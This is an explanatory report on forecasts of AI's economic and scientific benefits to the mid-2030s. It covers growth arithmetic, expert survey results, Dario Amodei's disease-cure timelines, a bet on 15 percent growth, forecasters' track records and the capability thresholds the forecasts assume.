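# Forecasts of AI's scientific and economic benefits over the next decade, and the capabilities they require

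## What counts as a benefit of AI, and how is it measured?

Forecasts of AI's benefits estimate how much AI will add to scientific knowledge, health and economic output over a given period, often about ten years. They come from economists, AI companies, policy institutes and professional forecasters, and vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US output by less than 2 percent in total over ten years, while others think world output could grow by more than 30 percent every year (Potlogea and Ho, 2025, *AI and explosive growth redux*). In medicine, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told investors in November 2026 that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Germany's former health minister Karl Lauterbach called such a timetable impossible (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*).

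The economic forecasts differ so much that listeners sometimes mishear them. A speaker on *Epoch After Hours*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, recalls telling a development economist that growth of 30 percent a year was plausible and being asked whether he meant per decade.

Much of this disagreement is about AI and its effects, but some of it arises because forecasts use different units and starting dates.

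### From capability to adoption to benefit

A forecast of AI's benefits combines claims about capability (what AI systems can do), adoption (how far firms, laboratories and households use them) and benefit (the output, knowledge or health that follows). For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. They argue that any forecast of AI's economic effects is unavoidably a joint forecast of capability and "diffusion", their word for adoption.

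A technology's full benefits can arrive decades after the technology itself. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of horsepower in the US economy until 1920. Polio vaccines date from the 1950s, but polio still caused a small number of cases each year when Amodei wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which distinguishes developing a cure from eradicating a disease. He guessed that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of very advanced AI. In August 2026 he conceded that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered (Constantin 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*).

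Capability needs a strict definition, because a system that succeeds once in a demonstration may be too costly or unreliable for daily work. Karger and colleagues told their respondents to treat a capability as achieved only if an AI system could do the job as cheaply and reliably as people do. They added that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use.

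Forecasters disagree about how capable AI will become and about how capable AI would affect the economy. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, emphasize capability. They say the high published estimates assume AI that can do almost any intellectual task, while the low ones consider only recent models, such as GPT-4 from 2023. Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast the economy under fixed levels of AI progress, and found that experts' long-run disagreement came mainly from beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The two findings are compatible, since one concerns published models and the other concerns people's beliefs. Updating the low estimates for newer AI systems would probably narrow the gap, but the survey suggests that a large part of it would remain.

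### The economic terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services an economy produces in a year. The figures here are adjusted for inflation, so that higher prices alone do not look like growth. GDP can rise because more people work, because firms buy more machines and buildings, or because the same people and machines produce more. Economists call output per unit of labour and capital combined total factor productivity, or TFP. A standard approximation splits growth into these parts:

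growth of GDP = growth of TFP + (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share of income × growth of labour)

Suppose capital earns a third of income and labour two thirds. If capital grows by 3 percent, labour by 0.6 percent and total factor productivity (TFP) by 1 percent, GDP grows by 2.4 percent: 1 point from capital, 0.4 from labour and 1 from TFP. Data centres are capital, so building them can raise GDP with no change in TFP. Labour productivity, a third common measure, is output per hour worked, and it rises with both TFP and capital per worker. A forecast for one of these measures therefore can't be used unchanged as a forecast for another.

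Forecasters also switch between levels and growth rates. A level forecast compares output in a given year with what it would have been without AI. A growth forecast gives the change per year. Economists state differences between growth rates in percentage points, so a rise from 2 to 3 percent is one percentage point. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate of each kind. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects that AI will make GDP 1.5 percent higher by 2035. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it. After a decade, that would make labour productivity roughly 4 to 14 percent higher, so the OECD's annual figures can't be compared directly with Penn Wharton's 1.5 percent, even though they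 look similar.

### How growth compounds

Growth compounds because each year's increase builds on the last. An economy growing at a yearly rate *g* for *n* years multiplies its output by (1 + *g*)ⁿ. Small differences in the rate therefore become very large differences in output:

| Growth per year | Output after ten years (today = 1) | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.22 | 35 |
| 4.7% | 1.58 | 15 |
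| 10% | 2.59 | 7.3 |
| 16.6% | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 13.8 | 2.6 |
| 100% | 1,024 | 1 |

The 2 percent row is close to the historical US growth rate, which stayed near that level through the arrival of electricity, modern chemistry and computers, according to a participant in *The Great Inflection?*, Asterisk's debate on AI and growth. The 30 percent row marks the usual threshold for "explosive growth", which *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines as world output growing more than 30 percent a year. Ten years at 20 percent would bring as much growth as about 92 years at 2 percent.

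The same formula turns a multiple into a yearly rate. Output that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, since 2 to the power of 1/15 is 1.047. Output that rises tenfold in 15 years grows by 16.6 percent a year. If AI makes GDP 7 percent higher after ten years than it would otherwise be, it has added about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth.

A forecast that output will grow by some multiple means very little unless it states the period. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* quotes an Anthropic researcher who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and it equates this with growth of 100 percent a year. That holds only if output doubles every year. Two doublings over the decade would require growth of about 15 percent a year, which is extraordinary by historical standards but far below 100 percent.

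It also matters whether a forecast refers to total output or output per person. Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20 percent a year and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's current GDP per person in five to ten years. If GDP per person grows by 20 percent a year from his starting figure of about $2,000, it reaches about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure is near China's level of roughly $13,000. If the 20 percent refers to total GDP and the population grows by 2.5 percent a year, GDP per person reaches about $9,700 after ten years.

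### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast describes what would follow if something else happened first, such as rapid AI progress by 2030. An unconditional forecast averages over every future the forecaster thinks possible, weighted by probability. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a 47 percent chance to moderate AI progress by 2030 and 14 percent to rapid progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. If rapid progress would add 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth, a 14 percent chance of it adds only about 0.2 points to the unconditional forecast. An economist can therefore think that very capable AI would change the economy a great deal and still publish an unconditional forecast close to the historical trend.

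A conditional forecast sounds much bolder than it is when quoted without its condition. RAND, an American research institute, compared a world in which AI only assists people with one in which autonomous AI can completely replace human workers. Across many simulations with varied inputs, annual growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher in the second world. The median difference was 2.6 points, so a minority of very high results pulled the average up. More importantly, RAND assumed that developers would make such AI safe and deploy it successfully, and it presented the result as an upper bound.

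### When does the clock start?

Amodei's forecasts about disease are the clearest case of forecasts whose condition can be left out when people repeat them. In the 2024 essay he wrote of a "5-10 year clock" that starts when "powerful AI" arrives, which he defines as AI that exceeds top experts in most fields, works on its own for long periods and runs in millions of copies. The period would end between 2032 and 2037 if powerful AI arrives in 2027, and between 2040 and 2045 if it arrives in 2035. Amodei thought in 2024 that it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. *The adolescence of technology* (Amodei, January 2026) still gave a range, from one or two years to considerably longer.

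In later public statements, Amodei counted from the time he was speaking. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported his September 2026 prediction that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. In November he gave investors a period of "less than a decade". EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* compared the November remark with the essay and noted that the essay's period depended on when AI arrived, not on a calendar year.

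The two versions agree only if powerful AI arrives soon. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 means before November 2036, so powerful AI has to appear by late 2031 if the work then takes five years, and has to be here already if it takes the full ten. The investor statement therefore includes a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive, which a listener could easily miss. Later that month Amodei made the condition explicit again, speaking of what sufficiently powerful AI could do and adding that "all we have are early results", as quoted in Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*.

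The end of the period depends heavily on whose arrival date is used. O'Neill and colleagues report that the median forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was 2062 in 2020 and 2032 by April 2026. Adding Amodei's five to ten years to the newer date gives 2037 to 2042. Computer scientists surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at all tasks by 2047, which would move the end of the period to the 2050s. That survey set a higher bar than Amodei does, since it included physical work, and it predates three years of fast progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the survey's date was 13 years earlier than the date from a survey held the year before.

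### Measuring scientific progress

Economists can add up the value of wheat and haircuts because both have prices. Scientific discoveries have no common unit, so forecasters rely on indirect measures. Amodei's best-known forecast uses years of ordinary human research. He expects powerful AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. This measure also requires guessing what scientists would have achieved without AI.

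That figure is based on a count of major discoveries. Amodei estimates that biologists make about one a year, that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of progress in biology, and that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as frequent. Ten times the usual rate for five to ten years gives the 50 to 100 years. The count is the weak point, because he gives no rule for what qualifies or how much weight each discovery gets. His list includes the gene-editing tool CRISPR, several kinds of microscopy and the germ theory of disease. Discoveries are also hard to date. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, about 25 years before anyone turned it into an editing tool.

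Approved drugs are easier to count, since regulators record each approval. But a count gives a cure the same weight as a drug with little benefit, and Amodei notes that the average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months. Approvals also come years after the research that made them possible.

Death rates and years of life are closer to what patients care about. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 years during the 20th century, and Amodei suggests that a compressed century of progress might double it again. But much of the earlier gain came from preventing deaths in childhood, and sanitation and better food contributed alongside medicine. The past trend offers little guidance because another doubling would require slowing ageing.

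Amodei observes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades, and considers a reduction of 95 percent or more possible. At 2 percent a year, death rates would fall by 64 percent in 50 years and by 87 percent in 100, and a 95 percent fall would take about 148 years. The trend therefore supports his claim that a century of progress would eliminate most cancer deaths, but a 95 percent reduction in that time would require a faster decline.

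### What GDP leaves out

GDP measures benefits in a common unit, but it can miss almost all of a large benefit. A sector's contribution to growth is roughly its share of total spending multiplied by its own growth rate. If computing makes up 2 percent of spending and its output grows by 30 percent a year, it adds 0.6 percentage points to GDP growth. If prices fall so far that its share shrinks to 0.5 percent, the same growth in output adds only 0.15 points. *On Not Feeling the AGI* recounts how agriculture's share shrank in this way, from about half of GDP to a couple of percent, because better methods made food so cheap.

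The gap between benefit and measured output is widest when a product is free. If millions of people get good medical or legal advice from a free chatbot, statisticians have no sale to record, only the advertising or other business that pays for the service. Measured output may even fall if those people would otherwise have paid a doctor or lawyer.

A cure can also lower measured GDP. If a single $2,000 treatment replaces ten years of care at $20,000 a year, spending on that patient falls by $198,000. This counts as a loss of output unless statisticians treat the cure as the same service at a lower price. A patient who returns to work adds to GDP, but a retired patient who gains ten healthy years adds mainly what he or she spends, since the years themselves have no market price.

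GDP can also overstate the benefits of AI, because it rises when a company builds a data centre, whether or not the AI inside it proves useful. O'Neill and colleagues go further and reject GDP growth as a goal for wealthy countries. They argue that economic activity remains closely tied to the use of energy and materials, and that extra income does little for wellbeing once people have met their needs, though economists still dispute the claim about wellbeing.

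## What do forecasters expect by the mid-2030s, and how good is their record?

Economists and experienced forecasters expect the US economy to grow only slightly faster in the 2030s than it does now. Several leaders and employees of AI companies expect growth of 10 percent a year or more. Nobody can check either forecast yet, but the record of recent predictions about AI and older promises about cancer and the human genome gives some idea of how far to trust them.

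### What 560 people expect

From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues ran their survey on AI's economic effects. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from companies and 25 from policy institutes), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and most of them finished in the top 2 percent of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

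The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the experts contacted completed it. The economists who did were younger, more often European and less cited than those invited, and only two were Nobel laureates or similarly well known. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region changed the results little. But weighting can't correct for a difference in interest, and people with strong views about AI may have been more willing to spend eight hours on the survey.

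Respondents forecast average US growth for the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050. They did so first without conditions and then for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The median forecasts were:

| Group | To 2030 | To 2030, rapid AI progress | To 2050 | To 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
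| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The US economy grew by about 2.4 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, and the unconditional forecasts imply that growth will continue at about that rate. But they are more optimistic than most official and commercial forecasts. Karger and colleagues collected nine other forecasts for 2025 to 2029, and eight of them were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. The two available forecasts for the late 2040s were 1.3 and 1.6 percent.

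The survey did not ask about 2035. Drawing a straight line between the two periods it covered, as the team does for its own projections, gives an unconditional economist forecast of 2.5 percent growth in the mid-2030s. Under rapid progress, the same method gives about 3.4 percent for economists and about 4.3 percent for AI experts. By 2050, the economy would be 25 percent larger under the economists' rapid-progress forecast than under their unconditional one, a gap about as large as all US growth since 2016.

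The forecasters behind these medians were very uncertain. Assuming rapid progress, the typical economist gave an 80 percent chance that growth around 2050 would fall between 1 and 7 percent, while the typical AI expert's 80 percent range was 2.3 to 9.3 percent. Growth of 10 percent would therefore surprise the typical AI expert, even 20 years after AI had surpassed people at most tasks.

Respondents also forecast some benefits that GDP leaves out. Economists expected median household income, adjusted for inflation, to rise from about $80,600 in 2023 to $100,000 by 2050 under rapid progress and $92,000 under slow progress. But they expected average life satisfaction to fall from 6.7 to 6.5 on a ten-point scale in the rapid case. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62 to 55 percent, with AI accounting for roughly 10 million of the lost jobs. AI experts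 forecast the highest growth but a lower household income than economists did, $95,000, and expected workers' share of national income to drop to 40 percent.

### Why faster AI changes the forecasts so little

Economists put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61 percent on average, and the chance of rapid progress alone at 14 percent. They expected substantial advances but still forecast ordinary growth. In their written reasons, they most often cited the decades it took for electricity, cars and personal computers to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Several doubted that any rich economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

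In Karger and colleagues' survey, the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect AI to bring major scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh everything else. Economists more generally also thought AI could add most to GDP through research and development, so AI's economic benefits depend largely on what it does for science.

Researchers disagree about why forecasts of economic growth differ. Cunningham (2025) compiled published predictions in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* and concluded that forecasters disagree about AI itself, mainly how fast its capabilities will advance. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by breaking down the total spread in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030. About 84 percent of the spread came from each forecaster's own uncertainty, 16 percent from disagreement about growth at a given level of AI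 progress, and 0.3 percent from disagreement about AI progress itself.

The last figure is so small because the typical economist thought rapid progress would raise growth by only about one percentage point. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 20 percent or more, and another quarter gave it less than 7 percent, but that 13-point difference changes the growth forecast by little more than 0.1 points. The economists disagreed far more about how fast the economy would grow under rapid progress, with the middle half of their forecasts ranging from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

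The result therefore depends on who answers. The probability of very capable AI matters a great deal to someone who thinks it would bring growth of 15 percent, but few such people seem to have been in the sample. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the survey showed charts of past growth, which may have pulled forecasts towards the historical rate. Respondents may also have interpreted "rapid" differently, since it covered both thinking and robotics. Most of those who departed from the description assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

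The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, and AI industry and policy staff, offers a partial check on Karger's results. In February 2026, its members gave rapid progress a higher probability than Karger's respondents had, but made almost the same economic forecasts.

### What AI companies and the public expect

Predictions from inside AI companies are several times higher than the economists' 2.5 percent a year. Amodei has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year, according to OODA Loop. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the coming decade could bring growth of 30 percent a year or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect economic doublings in the 2030s. Growth of 10 to 15 percent a year would make output 2.6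 to 4 times as large after ten years, compared with 1.28 times at 2.5 percent.

Part of the gap may arise because Amodei and Aschenbrenner both said "could", which commits them to no probability, whereas survey respondents gave the figure they thought as likely to be exceeded as not. Another part may arise because Amodei's "powerful AI" runs in millions of copies, which is probably a more extreme scenario than the survey's rapid progress. Still, the AI experts in the survey included 27 people from companies that build or apply advanced AI, and the group's median never exceeded 5.3 percent, so company leaders' figures are a poor guide to what people in the field expect.

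Cunningham's compilation expresses each forecast as the number of percentage points AI would add to annual growth. Goldman Sachs economists estimated 1.5 points in March 2023. Two months later, the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek estimated 2.8. In Karger's survey, the rapid and slow cases differed by 1.3 points for the period to 2030. Amodei's range implies roughly 8 to 13 points, so even the optimistic academic estimate is much closer to the survey's figure than to his.

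Anthropic's own economists have published something more cautious than their chief executive's remarks. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* describes their three scenarios for 2030:

| Scenario | Share of tasks using AI | GDP compared with no AI | Extra growth per year, if spread over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | 0.4 points |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | 2.0 points |
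| Extreme | almost a third | +32% | 7.2 points |

In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches almost 12 percent and workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Workers' total income is still about what it would have been without AI, because their smaller share comes from an economy a third larger. The scenarios leave out robotics, recessions and political opposition. Peter McCrory, one of the economists, presented them as a planning tool and said none was predetermined.

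The panel poll in Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth* asked economists a vaguer question, whether AI would lead to a "substantial increase" in the growth of income per person in the United States and Western Europe over ten years. The poll put no number on "substantial", so two economists with the same forecast could give opposite answers. Acemoglu replied that there was huge uncertainty and that the applications needed for substantial effects did not exist yet. Karger and colleagues report that most economists in the center's polling agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much.

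US adults also expect AI to make the economy grow faster, but not to create jobs, according to an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 people reported in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026). Their overall sentiment towards AI was lukewarm, at 42 on a scale of 100. In a late 2025 YouGov poll of almost 52,000 Americans for Anthropic, 48 percent put curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's among their three greatest hopes for AI, as reported in The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*. The poll did not measure how many people expect AI to deliver these cures.

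### A bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $60,000 that US GDP per person would grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it, according to the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

These are odds of 4 to 1, and a short calculation shows what they mean. Let *p* be the probability of such a year. For each dollar staked, the fast-growth side wins $4 with probability *p* and loses $1 with probability 1 − *p*:

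expected gain = 4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1

The expected gain is zero when *p* is 0.2. People should expect to profit on the fast-growth side if they think the chance is above 20 percent, and on Moll and Ho's side if they think it is lower. The side each of the five took therefore shows only whether they put the chance above or below 20 percent.

Even that inference assumes that a dollar is worth the same in both futures. The bettors adjusted the stakes for inflation, but people are richer in a country whose economy has just grown by 15 percent, so an extra dollar probably matters less to them. If it mattered half as much, the break-even probability for the fast-growth side would rise to one in three. MacAskill's case is different because, if he wins, Moll would pay the money to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

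The bet requires output per person to be 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. If output per person fell by 10 percent and then rose by 16 percent, it would be only about 4 percent above the old peak. The population figure includes only humans, even if statisticians one day count AI systems. The bet is settled using official US data and ends as soon as they show a qualifying quarter.

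The threshold is also very high. The fast-growth side would lose even if output per person grew 14 percent a year from 2026 to 2033, which would make it 2.5 times as large. It would also lose under Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which total growth would be about 9 percent a year if it came evenly. A win for Moll and Ho would therefore be consistent with most of the range between the economists' forecasts and Amodei's.

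Karger's economists would presumably take Moll's side. They gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance, and even if it happened, they saw only about a one-in-ten chance of growth averaging more than 5.5 percent to 2030. Their figures cover an earlier and longer period than the bet, which needs one exceptional year by 2033, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* calls the disagreement genuine and also leans towards Moll.

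### Recent forecasts of AI were mostly too low

Cautious groups have done badly at forecasting AI's capabilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

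Todd included his own forecasts, several of which he made as a member of LEAP in August 2025. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, more than most forecasters expected. The best score reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Most forecasters also expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks four times out of five by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

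Forecasts about research seem to have been even less accurate. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. He had assumed a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

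He attributes the errors to forecasters not knowing whether AI's faster progress in 2024 would last. Many, Todd included, predicted a rate between the old trend and the new one. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar mistake by its writer, whose mid-January forecast of the length of software tasks AI could handle in 2026 looked too low by early March.

Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The median for FrontierMath was 40 percent, which was only very slightly too low. The median for a test of simple computer tasks was 60 percent, while the result was 73 percent. The median for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low.

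AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website, tracks prominent predictions in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Only one of the five predictions it had settled by mid-August 2026 had come true, which was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

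The ledger and Todd disagree partly because they score predictions differently. The ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a near miss. The five cases also can't establish a success rate, because they were chosen for the attention they drew. But the one hit concerned a test, and three of the four misses concerned jobs or everyday work, where a system has to be useful as well as capable.

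### Earlier promises about medicine and growth

Medicine has a longer record of forecasts, and its best-known ones erred in the opposite direction by being too optimistic. In 1969 campaigners took out newspaper advertisements telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer, and proposed the country's 200th birthday in 1976 as a target. Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971, but the age-adjusted US death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third. In 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, director of the National Cancer Institute, set the goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015, but about 600,000 Americans died of cancer that year.

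The Human Genome Project is a closer parallel to AI, because its technical side went better than planned. Its medical benefits still came much later than predicted. Scientists finished the sequence in 2003, two years early, and the cost of reading a genome then fell from tens of millions of dollars to around a thousand. When President Clinton announced the first draft in 2000, he said it would transform the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most human diseases. Ten years later Francis Collins, who had led the project, conceded in *Nature* that it had not yet directly affected most people's health care.

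A list of famous disappointments like this one exaggerates how often forecasters are too hopeful. In 2020, for example, many experts doubted that a Covid-19 vaccine could arrive within 18 months, but regulators authorised the first ones in less than a year. The benefits of cancer research and genomics did come, but much later than promised. The disappointments are therefore better evidence about when Amodei's cures might arrive than about whether they are possible.

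Economic forecasts based on accelerating technology have a weaker record so far. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that machines able to improve themselves would accelerate technical progress, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* traces how he turned this into a theory of economic growth in a January 2001 essay. On this view, the growth rate should itself rise over time. It hasn't yet done so in the US, where the last ten-year period of growth above 3.5 percent a year ended in 2001, according to Karger and colleagues. Kurzweil's defenders can reply that the acceleration comes late, as it does on any such curve, but then a quarter of a century of ordinary growth can't count as evidence against the theory.

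### Does skill at forecasting capabilities carry over to benefits?

In Todd's results, most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. They were right, even though AI advanced much faster than they expected. This isn't strong evidence that they understand the economy, since "no large change" is the safest prediction over 18 months, but it does count against the idea that better AI quickly raises output.

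Revenue is an intermediate measure between capability and benefit, and most forecasters underestimated it too. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year in combined revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. This shows that customers find AI worth paying for, but the revenue equals only about a third of 1 percent of US GDP, and some of it comes from customers outside the US. Revenue was the one measure on which Todd may have been too optimistic, with a forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year.

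Raising the economists' probability of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent, as a reader might after seeing the capability results, adds only about 0.3 percentage points to their expected growth rate. This is because they expect growth to be less than one percentage point a year higher under rapid progress than under the alternatives. For expected growth to reach 10 percent, they would have to be wrong about how capable AI affects an economy, and test scores in mathematics and programming provide almost no evidence about that.

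Forecasters also get far less practice with benefits than with benchmarks. They can check a benchmark prediction within months and learn from the error, as Todd did when he adopted the faster trend at the end of 2025. A prediction about GDP or cancer deaths in 2035 can be checked only once, and never if it depends on a condition that isn't met, such as powerful AI by 2030. AI may not help much with these predictions yet. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional questions first among the remaining problems.

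Adoption is easier to check, and early figures suggest the economists underestimated it. They expected workers to use generative AI in about 10 percent of working hours by 2030, up from roughly 3 percent in 2024. On a closely related measure, the share of work tasks done with AI's help, most forecasters expected 4 percent by the end of 2025, but the actual share was 5.7 percent. If use keeps rising by about two points a year, it will reach the economists' 2030 figure around the end of 2027.

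## What would AI have to be able to do?

A forecast of AI's benefits assumes a capability threshold, the level of ability AI must reach before those benefits can follow. Most forecasters leave this threshold vague, but Amodei describes his in detail, as do Karger and colleagues. Amodei's powerful AI thinks better than any person but has no body, while the most advanced AI in Karger and colleagues' survey can also do physical work such as plumbing repairs.

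### Amodei's definition of powerful AI

Amodei expects powerful AI to resemble today's large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, and gives it six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. This supplies the ideas, such as proofs of unsolved theorems.
- It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and does it better than the most capable people. This lets it act on its ideas.
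- It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary. The time people have for supervision then no longer limits how much AI they can use.
- It can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, although it has no body. It can therefore produce new data as well as analyse old data.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This supplies the quantity of work.
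- The copies can work on separate tasks or together on one, perhaps with groups trained for particular jobs. Many projects can then advance at once.

The speed range is based on the AI systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds. A million copies running at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses.

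Breadth of knowledge may matter as much as depth. Jones (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that each researcher knows a shrinking share of human knowledge because the total keeps growing. A system with expert knowledge of many fields could make connections that specialists miss.

The definition gives no price and no error rate. Amodei implies that the AI is affordable, since the computers that run it already exist, and that it is reliable, since it outperforms the best people. But an AI system could solve harder problems than any scientist and still make too many careless mistakes to work alone for a week.

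### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

Karger and colleagues gave their respondents three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature like a capable PhD student, but rarely finds new solutions to hard problems | Runs laboratories with human assistants and improves solar cells or fusion reactor parts | Cuts years of research to months, weeks or days, and creates bespoke cancer cures |
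| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person eight hours | Almost all that take up to five days | Does them all at least as well as any human freelancer |
| Office work | Well-defined tasks of up to an hour | Projects of several days, with suppliers and budgets | Runs a publisher or film studio like a highly competent chief executive |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer Prize quality |
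| Driving | Still can't drive everywhere without a person | Goes anywhere a human driver can | Also drives off-road, and is 99.9% safer than people |
| Housework | Loads a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Loads one in any US home as fast as most people | Works in any home in the world and repairs the plumbing |

The survey's conditions on cost and reliability apply in all three scenarios. The computing must cost no more than a suitable professional would have earned in 2025 for the same working time. Read literally, this is a strict test for a fast system, because AI that finishes a day's work in an hour must cost no more than an hour's pay. Reliability has no fixed figure, but usually means doing at least as well as professionals in the job. A separate question about household robots was more exact, requiring a single robot to do at least four of five chores,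 such as laundry and basic cooking, as well as the typical person and succeed more than 99 percent of the time.

Amodei's powerful AI requires more thinking ability than the survey's rapid scenario but less physical ability, so it could arrive years before the rapid scenario if robotics takes longer to develop. The economists' forecast of 3.5 percent growth by 2050 assumes AI with both kinds of ability by 2030, so robotics can't explain why their forecast is so far below Amodei's 10 to 15 percent.

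### Abilities that may arrive separately

Both thresholds combine abilities that AI could acquire at different times. For example, expert reasoning means solving a hard problem that someone has already stated, whereas choosing a good problem requires judging which answers would matter and which are within reach. *Does AI speed up research?* describes how the scientist Richard Hamming asked colleagues to name the most important problem in their field, and then asked what they were working on. Hamming thought courage and aesthetic vision mattered more for groundbreaking research than raw intelligence.

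If AI becomes better at answering questions than at choosing them, people may still have to make the harder choices about which questions to pursue. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models research questions as harder to answer the further they are from existing knowledge. In the model, when AI geniuses become plentiful, human geniuses move to the most distant questions, where their advantage over AI is greatest.

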